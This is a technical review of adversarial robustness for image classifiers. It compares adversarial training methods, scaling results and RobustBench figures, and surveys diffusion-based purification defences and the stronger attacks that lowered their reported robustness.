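Some versions of adversarial training need less computation. RobustBench lists three CIFAR-10 networks from research on fast adversarial training, with robust accuracy between 43% and 45%. The original network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04%, so the fast methods are about as robust as the 2017 method, but far less robust than the current leaders.

### TRADES

The plain objective trains the network only on attacked images. TRADES, which Zhang and co-authors published in 2019, brings the unaltered image back. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, write its objective as

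$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the attack has moved the network's class probabilities from those it gave the clean image. The weight $\beta$ balances the two terms.

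Suppose network A gives a cat photograph 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", and an attack changes this to 60% and 40%. Network B starts at 70% and 30%, and the attack changes this to 65% and 35%. The clean loss is 0.105 for A and 0.357 for B, while the divergence is 0.226 for A and 0.006 for B. With $\beta = 1$, the total loss is 0.33 for A and 0.36 for B, so training favours A. With $\beta = 5$, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues use, the totals are 1.24 and 0.38, so training favours B. Raising $\beta$ therefore favours networks whose predictions change little under attack, even if they give the correct class a lower probability on clean images.

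On RobustBench, the original TRADES network has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy, compared with 87.14% and 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture. The TRADES network is about two points lower in clean accuracy and nine points higher in robust accuracy, which is consistent with the formula, although the two training recipes also differ in other details. TRADES needs one extra forward pass per training step. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, this adds about 30% to the computation when the attack uses one step and 8% when it uses ten.

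### Robust overfitting

Engineers can often keep training an ordinary network long after it fits the training images without harming its test accuracy. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images tends to peak and then fall even as it keeps rising on the training images, a problem called robust overfitting. Wizwand's *Image Classification on CIFAR-100 (test) (Robust and Natural Accuracy)*, a page that collects results from papers, lists a 2021 run of plain adversarial training at 8/255. Robust accuracy peaked at 26.8% and ended at 19.38%, while clean accuracy rose from 52.29% to 53.27%. These are second-hand figures for one run, but they show how an engineer who tracked only clean accuracy would have kept the less robust network.

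The simplest remedy is to attack a held-out set of images periodically during training and keep the weights that classify the attacked images most accurately. Debenedetti and colleagues did this with a 40-step PGD attack, but they used part of the test set, which can slightly inflate the final score. A separate validation set avoids this problem. Another common remedy is to average the weights over many updates, which smooths out the effect of individual batches. With the usual decay rate of 0.995, the average mostly reflects the last few hundred updates.

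More images also help, since a network cannot memorise images that it sees only once. For their scaling experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues generated enough images to show the network each one only once, with rare exceptions.

### Unlabelled and generated images

Schmidt and colleagues used a Gaussian model to show that robust learning can need many more samples than ordinary learning, but not all of the extra images need human labels. The second term of the TRADES loss doesn't use labels, and an ordinary classifier can predict the labels of new images for the first term. For example, the undefended network that RobustBench lists for comparison classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Although it classifies none correctly under attack, it could still label clean images for training a robust network.

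Generative models can also supply the images. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures step by step, can produce as many CIFAR-like images of a chosen class as the engineer has time to generate. The table shows how additional images affected one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10. The figures come from RobustBench. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy under any known attack.

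| Training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| CIFAR-10 and extra images from outside it | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10 and 1 million generated images | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-10 and 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| CIFAR-10 and 50 million images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

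The first two rows come from the same paper, so the gain of almost nine points is probably due mainly to the extra images. The later rows also include changes to the training recipe. Even so, by 2021 training with generated images matched training with outside images on robust accuracy, and in 2023 half as many images from a better generator gave higher robust accuracy.

It is not obvious why generated images help when the generator learns from the same 50,000 images as the classifier. If photographs were Gaussian noise around a pattern, the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues would apply to the two together as it does to any learner with 50,000 images. But photographs have structure that a diffusion model seems to capture and plain adversarial training misses. This supports Yang and colleagues, who blamed weak training methods rather than a limit in the data.

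### How far more data and computation can go

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effects of network size, number of images and image quality together. They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. By changing the generator and its number of steps they produced sets with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. They then fitted the loss under attack to a formula of this kind:

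$$L = \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B}{D^{q}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of weights in the network and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. $E$ remains however large both become, but better images lower it. In one fit, $E$ was 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images.

The quality of generated images also affects how best to divide extra computation between a larger network and more images. With good images, the best use of four times the computation was a network about 2.2 times as large and about 1.8 times as many images. With the poorest set, it was a network 2.8 times as large and only 1.5 times as many images, since the network learns little from additional bad images.

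Zekai Wang and co-authors set the earlier record in 2023 with the network in the last row of the table, but that network turned out to be too large for its training set. With the same amount of training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with less than a third as many weights on more images and reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, almost a point higher. A larger run reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy. It used 500 million training samples, including 300 million distinct generated images, with one CIFAR-10 photograph for every seven generated images. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% under AutoAttack and 93.27% clean accuracy, though the generator that produced those images had been trained on CIFAR-10 photographs.

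The same formulas predict that accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for the record network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the computation would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics cards of 2024.

To find out why there should be a ceiling, they looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions first and the originals afterwards. Their accuracy was about a quarter lower on the attacked versions. If people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer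 showed the labelled object. For 39% of those, most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Three colleagues are a small sample, and the attack targeted the network, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how robust people would be to attacks aimed at them. The close match with the formula may be partly luck. The invalid images are still a problem for the benchmark, because an adversarial example is supposed to keep its true label. CIFAR-10 passes the separation check easily, yet a change of 8/255 can make people give some of its images a different label.

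Robustness to small perturbations evidently doesn't make a network classify more unusual images as people do, even though robust networks and people can be fooled by the same images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images designed to make pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagree, and asked sixty participants to choose between the two competing labels. On the images designed to make a given network disagree with another, that network matched individual participants 49% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

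Debenedetti and colleagues had already found in 2023 that accuracy under attack rises slowly with computation. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, loss, number of attack steps, length of training and use of generated images. The best accuracy under AutoAttack grew as computation to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the computation would raise accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to computation.

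These experiments used at most one million generated images. Most of the extra computation went into larger networks, more attack steps and repeated passes over the same images. Bartoldson and colleagues added images as the networks grew, which helps to explain how they gained three points on a benchmark that seemed stuck. The two sets of results still agree about the long run. Extending the 2023 curve from 73.71% to 90% would take around 500 million times more computation, not far from the gap between $10^{21}$ and $10^{30}$. (The exponent is rounded to a single digit, so that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.)

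Debenedetti and colleagues also found that the use of generated images, the loss function and the number of weights best predicted a network's robustness. The choice between plain training and TRADES made a large difference without generated images, as did weight averaging. These choices mattered less when generated images were used, and network size mattered more. A team with few images will therefore probably need to spend more time tuning the training recipe.

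### Whether ordinary data can replace attacks in training

Many vision networks now learn from billions of ordinary images, but that alone may not make them robust. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 existing networks whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested the networks on ImageNet classes with six kinds of altered image: random changes to colour, brightness or contrast, two families of overlaid geometric patterns, pasted objects, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions. The changes could be any size, and none of the attacks used gradients.

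A tenfold larger training set was associated with a 3.2-point lower attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassified once they were altered. But networks trained on more data also tended to be larger. After separating the two effects, the team attributed a reduction of only 0.46 points to a tenfold increase in data and 12.5 points to a tenfold increase in network size.

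Data quality seemed to matter more than the number of images. The best network, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. The SigLIP networks came close to that rate with roughly 155 times as many images. These networks also differ in architecture and training objective, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of image selection.

The alterations in this experiment are closer to natural corruption than to an attack, because no attacker searched for the worst change to each image. The results therefore provide little evidence about robust accuracy against AutoAttack, and they don't contradict the gains from extra images in adversarial training. In a smaller, more relevant test, the same team fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on images covered with geometric patterns. The networks generalised to new shapes, sizes and rotations of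 the pattern, but not to new colours.

### Current standings on RobustBench

In April 2026, RobustBench showed no CIFAR-10 entry newer than 2024. *VanillaBench* and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) confirm that little had changed by the summer. The latter still ranks the 73.71% network first on CIFAR-10 and the 2023 network by Zekai Wang and co-authors first on CIFAR-100.

| Image set and L-infinity budget | Leading network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
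|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, 50 million generated images | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% (AutoAttack only) |

The ImageNet figure, which comes from *VanillaBench*, may be too high because it relies on MeanSparse, an operator that engineers add after adversarial training to suppress small variations in the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, above the leader. An attack using BPDA, a technique for getting around steps with unhelpful gradients, then reduced it to 73.10%, below the same network without the operator. On CIFAR-100, the figure on RobustBench fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, also below the unmodified network. Swin-L is still strong without the operator. Reznik and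 colleagues list 62.3% for an adversarially trained Swin-L on a sample of 1,000 images, with a margin of error of about three points. Higher results may exist outside the leaderboard.

### The cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, compares all 186 adversarially trained networks in RobustBench's four main tables with ordinary ones. Its most useful measure takes each adversarially trained network's accuracy and subtracts the published clean accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture.

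Often nobody has published such a figure, so Niklas Bunzel, who built the benchmark, used a proxy, a related architecture whose ordinary accuracy is known. For WideResNet-70-16, for instance, he used the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. Of the 184 networks he could match, 90 have exact matches and 94 have proxies. The losses below are averages in percentage points.

| Image set and budget | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches only |
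|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 networks) |

These numbers come from the tables in *VanillaBench*, because some of its figure captions contradict them. One caption says that no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, which cannot be right because the average is 87.49%.

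The CIFAR-100 loss of 17.5 points also looks too high. According to *VanillaBench*, the CIFAR-100 network with the best AutoAttack score has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. This implies that the proxy's clean accuracy is 95.34%, exactly the figure given for it on CIFAR-10. WideResNet-28-10, a comparable network, reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training. The CIFAR-100 comparison seems to include a CIFAR-10 result by mistake, perhaps for several networks. The exact-match loss of 14 points is more reliable, though it is based on only ten networks.

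The number of classes cannot fully explain how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, because ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100 but a smaller drop. The datasets also differ in training images per class, with 500 for CIFAR-100, 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and more than 1,000 for ImageNet. In addition, the ImageNet perturbation budget is half as large, its images have far more pixels, and its robust networks use different and often newer architectures. The ranking of the datasets depends on how the drop is measured. Adversarial training roughly triples the error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images, from about 4% to 12.5%, but multiplies it by only about 1.7 on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on ImageNet. Training the same network on the same CIFAR-100 images twice, once with the 100 fine labels and once with the dataset's 20 broader groups, would better isolate the effect of the number of classes.

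The averages understate what a new project can expect because they include networks from as far back as 2018. On CIFAR-10, the mean clean accuracy of new robust networks rose from 84.56% in 2020 to 93.16% in 2023. The current leader is only about 2.3 points below an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, but it is a much larger network and was trained on 300 million generated images.

### When adversarial training is the right choice

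Adversarial training makes the most sense for a team that controls the training run and has either plenty of images or a generator that works well in its domain. A good generator usually needs plenty of images too. CIFAR-10 has unusually good generators because researchers have tuned diffusion models on it for years. A hospital with a few hundred scans cannot expect a generator of the same quality, and may do better to start from a network that others have trained for robustness on a large image set.

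Adversarial training also suits tight limits on prediction time, since the trained network needs only one forward pass per image. The leading networks are large, but smaller ones can be nearly as robust. Debenedetti and colleagues count 77.6 billion operations per prediction for WideResNet-70-16 and 10.5 billion for WideResNet-28-10. On RobustBench, the best robust accuracy for the smaller architecture is 67.73%, three points below the best for the larger one. Training on generated images can also make up for a large difference in size. PreActResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, reaches 58.50% robust accuracy with 100 million generated images, while WideResNet-70-16, with 267 million weights, reaches 57.14% without any.

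The engineer also has to know what kind of change to expect, because adversarial training needs a specific norm and perturbation budget, and robustness to one kind of change often doesn't carry over to others. For example, training against faint L-infinity noise may not protect a classifier from a sticker on a road sign.

Where mistakes on ordinary images are serious and attacks are rare, the loss of clean accuracy may decide whether to use adversarial training. If a system classifies a million clean images a day, losing two percentage points of accuracy adds 20,000 mistakes a day, even if no one ever attacks it. The engineer should measure the loss on the project's own images by training the same architecture with and without attacks, because the published averages for CIFAR and ImageNet differ too much to predict it.

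## Purifying or adapting at test time

Purifiers, which clean each image before it reaches the classifier, suit organisations that cannot retrain their network, perhaps because a regulator approved the current version. Most purifiers learn only what normal images look like, so in principle they can also help against unanticipated attacks, whereas adversarial training prepares a network for one norm and budget. But researchers have repeatedly overestimated how much robustness purification provides.

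### Compression and blurring

The simplest purifiers are ordinary image operations. JPEG compression divides an image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, rewrites each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, usually most heavily for the finest ones. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. Both remove fine detail, and attacks that choose each pixel's change separately tend to add a lot of it. If an attack adds 8/255 to some pixels and subtracts it from their neighbours in a chequerboard pattern, averaging over 2 × 2 blocks cancels the attack.

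But an attacker who knows about the averaging can shift all four pixels of a block by 8/255 in the same direction, and the average then shifts by the full 8/255 too. This leaves the attacker fewer patterns to choose from, but often still enough to fool the classifier.

The rounding in JPEG doesn't stop BPDA, which treats the transform as if it returned the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how different purifiers change clean images and finds that averaging, Gaussian blur and JPEG change them very little, so BPDA's approximation is nearly accurate. Simple transforms therefore offer low-compute protection against attackers who don't expect them, but add little against those who do.

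### Diffusion purification step by step

Diffusion models change the image much more. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, the method that most later purifiers build on. It works as follows:

1. Add noise to the incoming image $x_a$. For a chosen noise level $t^*$ between 0 and 1, compute

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

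where $\alpha$ falls from 1 at $t^* = 0$ to nearly 0 at $t^* = 1$.

2. Remove the noise gradually. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the direction in which the noisy image would become more probable, called the score. The purifier moves the image a little in that direction, adds a small amount of fresh noise and repeats this until it gets back to $t = 0$.

3. Give the result to the ordinary classifier.

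The noise level is the main setting. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the content of the image. A CIFAR-sized image shows how sharp this conflict is. Diffusion models usually work with pixel values from −1 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or about 0.063. If the attacker moves all 3,072 numbers by that much, the perturbation $\delta$ has a Euclidean length of about 3.5. After the first step, the noisy versions of the clean and the altered image lie

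$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}\;\lVert\delta\rVert$$

standard deviations of noise apart. The last column below gives the error rate of the best possible test for telling them apart, for someone who knows both images. Pure guessing would be wrong half the time.

| $\alpha$ | Image contrast kept | Noise per pixel | Error rate of the best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.32 | about 1 in 10 million |
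| 0.5 | 71% | 0.71 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 0.95 | 28% |

At $\alpha = 0.9$, the noise on each pixel is five times as large as the perturbation, but it hides almost none of the attack. As in the toy cat-and-dog classifier, the random noise mostly cancels while the attack adds up. Noise alone begins to hide the attack only when little of the image is left, so at practical noise levels the denoiser has to remove most of the attack.

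Nie and colleagues proved that clean and altered images become statistically more alike as the noise grows. They also limited how far the purified image $\hat x$ can end up from the clean image $x$. In terms of $\alpha$, their bound says that with high probability

$$\lVert \hat x - x \rVert \;\le\; \lVert\delta\rVert + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\alpha}-1}\;C_1 + \tfrac12 \ln\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right) C_2$$

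where $C_1$ depends on the number of pixels and $C_2$ on the size of the score. The last two terms grow with the noise level, which is the argument for keeping it low. The bound is too loose to choose a value, though. For the CIFAR-sized image at $\alpha = 0.9$, the middle term alone is more than 26, over seven times the length of the perturbation. Nor does it promise that purification will bring the image any closer to the clean one.

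Engineers therefore choose $t^*$ by experiment. On CIFAR-10, *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that clean accuracy falls as the noise level rises, while robust accuracy is highest at a moderate level. Less noise means fewer denoising steps, which makes it easier for an attacker to compute gradients. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization* (2023) lists this sensitivity to $t^*$ and the need for many sequential network evaluations as the two main drawbacks of diffusion purification. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) proposes setting the noise level for each image based on the size of its score.

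### Three robustness figures for DiffPure

DiffPure seemed at first to beat adversarial training. Nie and colleagues reported an advantage of up to 5.44 points on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Later tests with the same L-infinity budget of 8/255 gave much lower figures, which *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) collects. In all three rows, the attacker knows the weights of both the classifier and the diffusion model.

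| Robust accuracy | Attack | What the attacker knows about the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 70.64% | AutoAttack, with gradients from the adjoint method | How the purifier generates it |
| 46.84% | PGD with EOT and full gradients | How the purifier generates it |
| 16.8% | White-box attack with the randomness fixed | The exact random numbers used for classification |

The drop from 70.64% to 46.84% comes from a better attack. Computing a gradient through all the denoising steps normally requires storing each step's intermediate results, so longer purification needs more memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which needs constant memory because it solves a second equation backwards through the process, but its gradients are only approximate. Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), recommended PGD with EOT and the full gradient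 instead. Another team later obtained 45.83%, so the lower figure doesn't seem to be specific to one implementation.

The 16.8% figure comes from a test with a stronger attacker, who knows every random number the purifier will use. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) introduced this test and concluded that diffusion purifiers depend on randomness to avoid effective attacks and are poor at removing the perturbation itself.

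The 16.8% figure is a disputable estimate of how a deployed purifier would perform, because a real system normally draws new random numbers for every image, and no attacker can know them in advance. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) explicitly deny the attacker access to the state of the random number generator, as Athalye and colleagues did in their definition of a white-box attack. An attacker who knows the random numbers, as the 16.8% figure assumes, becomes realistic if a company fixes the random seed to make its results reproducible, or if its generator is predictable.

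However, 46.84% may also be too high. Liu and Wei point out that EOT finds a perturbation that works against the average of many random purifiers, but the perturbation then has to fool one particular purifier. They found an average correlation of only 0.17 between EOT perturbations and those of an attacker who knows the random numbers, compared with 0.08 between perturbations from two different sets of fixed random numbers. EOT therefore gets closer to the right direction than a random guess, but is still far off. The 46.84% is best read as an upper bound on robustness to an attacker who has one attempt, and 16.8% as a measure of what the purifier can do without the help of randomness.

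### Compression and randomness

Liu and Wei use this distinction to divide the robust accuracy of a purifier into two parts:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{accuracy with fixed randomness} + \text{gain from randomness}$$

In their own CIFAR-10 tests, a diffusion purifier had 59.3% robust accuracy under PGD with EOT and 23.7% when the attacker knew the random numbers. The attacker's uncertainty about those numbers therefore accounted for 35.6 of the 59.3 points. On ImageNet at 4/255, the corresponding accuracies were 59.0% and 29.5%, though the attacks used BPDA instead of full gradients. The 16.8% comes from a separate experiment by other researchers.

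Liu and Wei found that purification moves altered images further from the clean ones, so a return towards the clean image does not explain the 23.7 points. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the clean images rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards, and the purified images also looked less like the clean ones according to a standard measure of visual similarity. This held for every attack and sampling method they tried. *Shared Vulnerabilities* also reports that purification rarely restores the original image and mostly smooths or redirects the perturbation.

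With its random numbers fixed, the purifier compresses small differences between images. When Liu and Wei purified many slightly altered copies of an image this way, the cloud of copies shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24, so an attacker's change became about four times smaller before reaching the classifier. The cloud's new centre was a redrawn version of the original image, which the classifier usually still labelled correctly. With fresh random numbers for each copy, the cloud expanded to a radius of 3.28.

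They define the compression rate for a small change $\eta$ as

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\lVert f(x+\eta) - f(x)\rVert}{\lVert\eta\rVert}$$

where $f$ is the purifier with its randomness fixed. A lower value means stronger compression. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for different amounts of noise.

| Noise steps | Compression rate | Robust accuracy, randomness fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
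| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

Results from two other sampling methods lie on the same curve, so the relationship doesn't depend on one design. Measuring the compression rate requires only random changes to clean images, not gradients, so a team can quickly compare candidate purifiers on its own data before running computationally heavy attacks. However, the measurement can miss the changes an attacker would look for. Liu and Wei found that diffusion models mainly compress changes that take an image away from natural images, while changes that resemble natural variation survive.

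### Repeated attempts and smooth perturbations

Randomness also protects less when an attacker can try again. Suppose the classifier mislabels an altered image after 10% of purifications. A test that purifies the image once will count it as robust nine times out of ten, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) warn that the usual single test understates this risk.

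In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) examined the problem in more detail and found errors in the gradient code of earlier evaluations. In some programs, rounding gave the denoiser slightly different time steps in the forward and backward passes. Others left out part of the gradient when the purifier used the incoming image to guide each denoising step. Kassis and colleagues corrected these errors and averaged over random draws in parallel, which made larger samples practical.

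They attacked DiffPure with AutoAttack on 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. For 17.19% of the images, the classifier was right on all ten purified copies throughout the attack. That is close to the 16.8% figure, even though this attacker doesn't know the random numbers. The test favours the attacker because it checks ten copies at each of up to 100 attack steps and counts a single error at any point as a success. A login system that blocks users after ten failures would allow far fewer attempts, while a spam filter may not limit them at all.

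Kassis and colleagues recommend classifying several purified copies of an image and taking a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, a vote over ten copies raised robust accuracy to 39.45%. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy was 12.11% under the strict test and 29.69% with a vote over eight copies. When the attack used BPDA instead of the true gradient, the CIFAR-10 vote appeared to have 72.27% robust accuracy, nearly twice as much. *Shared Vulnerabilities* attributes this gap to BPDA's assumption that the purifier returns clean images unchanged, which is badly wrong because a diffusion purifier redraws even those.

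According to Kassis and colleagues, an attacker with accurate gradients can control the denoiser's output, so the perturbation doesn't need to survive denoising. Like the classifier, the denoiser is a neural network, and a small change to the image alters its output at every later step. The attacker can choose changes that make the denoiser itself generate features of the wrong class.

Kassis and colleagues then designed an attack that also defeated the majority vote. It learns a separate smoothing filter for each pixel, so neighbouring pixels change together. The resulting low-frequency perturbations survive denoising better than pixel-by-pixel changes. Under the attack, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 3.13%, even with a vote over 128 copies. On ImageNet it was zero for all three classifiers tested.

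This result cannot be compared with the 39.45%, because the low-frequency attack has no 8/255 limit. Instead, it keeps the altered image within a small perceptual distance of the original, measured by a neural network trained to compare images roughly as people do. The attack also reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier to 0.78%. Low-frequency attacks therefore threaten both families of defence and are not a good reason to switch from purification to adversarial training.

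### AMRM-Pure and TARO

Newer purifiers often adjust the incoming image by optimisation instead of following one denoising path. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the others. An adversarial perturbation disrupts how the model matches related patches, which makes the reconstruction worse. AMRM-Pure changes the image in small steps to reduce the reconstruction error, which is intended to remove the perturbation too.

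Its best version uses a diffusion model, fine-tuned with a classification loss, for the reconstruction. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 62.13% robust accuracy and 93.11% clean accuracy. Without fine-tuning, robust accuracy was 50.57%. The attack was PGD with 200 steps and 20 EOT samples, on 512 images with five random seeds.

Dou and colleagues also compare the fine-tuned version's 75.83% accuracy under AutoAttack with that of adversarially trained networks. This comparison is too favourable to AMRM-Pure, because their own PGD attack had already reduced its accuracy to 62.13%, slightly below the 63.35% they list for an adversarially trained network of the same architecture.

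The 62.13% figure could fall further. The published algorithm adjusts the image using only the sign of the gradient, and the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who differentiates the algorithm exactly therefore learns nothing about how the adjustments respond to the perturbation. A useful further test would be an attack that replaces the sign function with a smooth approximation.

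Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, combine denoised copies of the image from different noise levels. With two levels, the purifier repeatedly moves the image towards the target

$$u_\gamma = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

where $u_c$ comes from the noisier copy and $u_f$ from the less noisy one. The first has lost more of the perturbation but also more detail, and the second restores some of that detail. In a test of several settings on CIFAR-10, $\gamma = 1.5$ gave the best robust accuracy against L-infinity attacks.

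Basic TARO had 88.27% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, far above any adversarially trained network. But this was under a PGD attack that approximated the gradient through the purifier with a single step. Under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5, the same version had 69.21%. Accuracy is normally higher under the L2 attack, as with DiffPure, which had 51.25% for L-infinity and 82.11% for L2 in the same tests. This suggests that the L-infinity attack on TARO was too weak. A further experiment in the paper supports this, with basic TARO at 71.09% on 128 images under AutoAttack with gradients through the whole purification process.

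A variant of TARO adds a second network trained on examples of adversarial perturbations. Its robust accuracy was 87.50% under the same full-gradient attack. Wesego and Rooshenas also tested it against the low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak*. Standard diffusion purifiers had 0.0% robust accuracy, while the variant had 90.10%, averaged over three trials with 64 images. With so few images, sampling error alone is about seven points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the attack was as effective against TARO as against the purifiers it was designed for.

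In the same paper, Wesego and Rooshenas restored a missing part of the gradient when attacking CLIPure, a purifier for the image-and-text model CLIP, and its robust accuracy fell from the published 91.1% to 0.0%. CLIPure adjusts the image by following a gradient, so the attacker needs the gradient of that gradient, which the software discards by default. Kassis and colleagues found a similar problem in MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the image only as a guide. Its robust accuracy fell from 92.67% to 25.78%, even with a majority vote over 128 copies. Wesego and Rooshenas took this problem into account for TARO, but nobody seems to have published an independent test of either TARO or AMRM-Pure.

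### Defences that optimise for each image

Purifiers of this kind belong to a wider group of adaptive test-time defences, which run an optimisation for every image. Some change the image, while others change the network's weights or internal activations. Croce and colleagues retested nine of them in 2022 and compared each with its static network, the same classifier without the adaptive step. The table shows seven of the nine, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

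| Adaptive defence | Prediction time compared with static network | Reported robust accuracy | Retested | Static network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural differential-equation layer | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Auxiliary purifying network | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Optimisation with added noise | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
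| Score-based generative purifier | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Optimisation with extra images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Self-supervised purifier | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

None of the nine test-time defences improved significantly on the best static networks, and four made an already robust network slightly worse. The score-based purifier raised an undefended network's robust accuracy from zero to 33.7%, but adversarially trained networks of moderate size are much more robust and take a fraction of the time.

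The anti-adversary layer shows how such a defence can look effective. It changes each image to make the classifier more confident of its initial prediction, the reverse of what an attacker does. This makes gradient-based attacks harder, but if the initial prediction is wrong, the layer reinforces the mistake. Croce and colleagues attacked it with a gradient-free method that uses only the predicted labels, and robust accuracy was identical with and without the layer.

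The test of the differential-equation layer had a simpler flaw, in that most of its supposedly adversarial images were clean. The layer's developers had run AutoAttack on the static network and shown the resulting images to the defended one. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, which happened often because the static network was fairly robust. When every image was actually perturbed, robust accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.

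These results are also the clearest evidence on whether to put a purifier in front of an adversarially trained network. Three of the purifiers in the table reduced the robust accuracy of already robust networks by 1.0 to 5.5 points, although in principle a purifier could help by shrinking the perturbation and leaving the network to tolerate the rest. A team that wants to combine the two should first measure the robust network alone, then adopt the combination only if it does better under an attack on the whole system.

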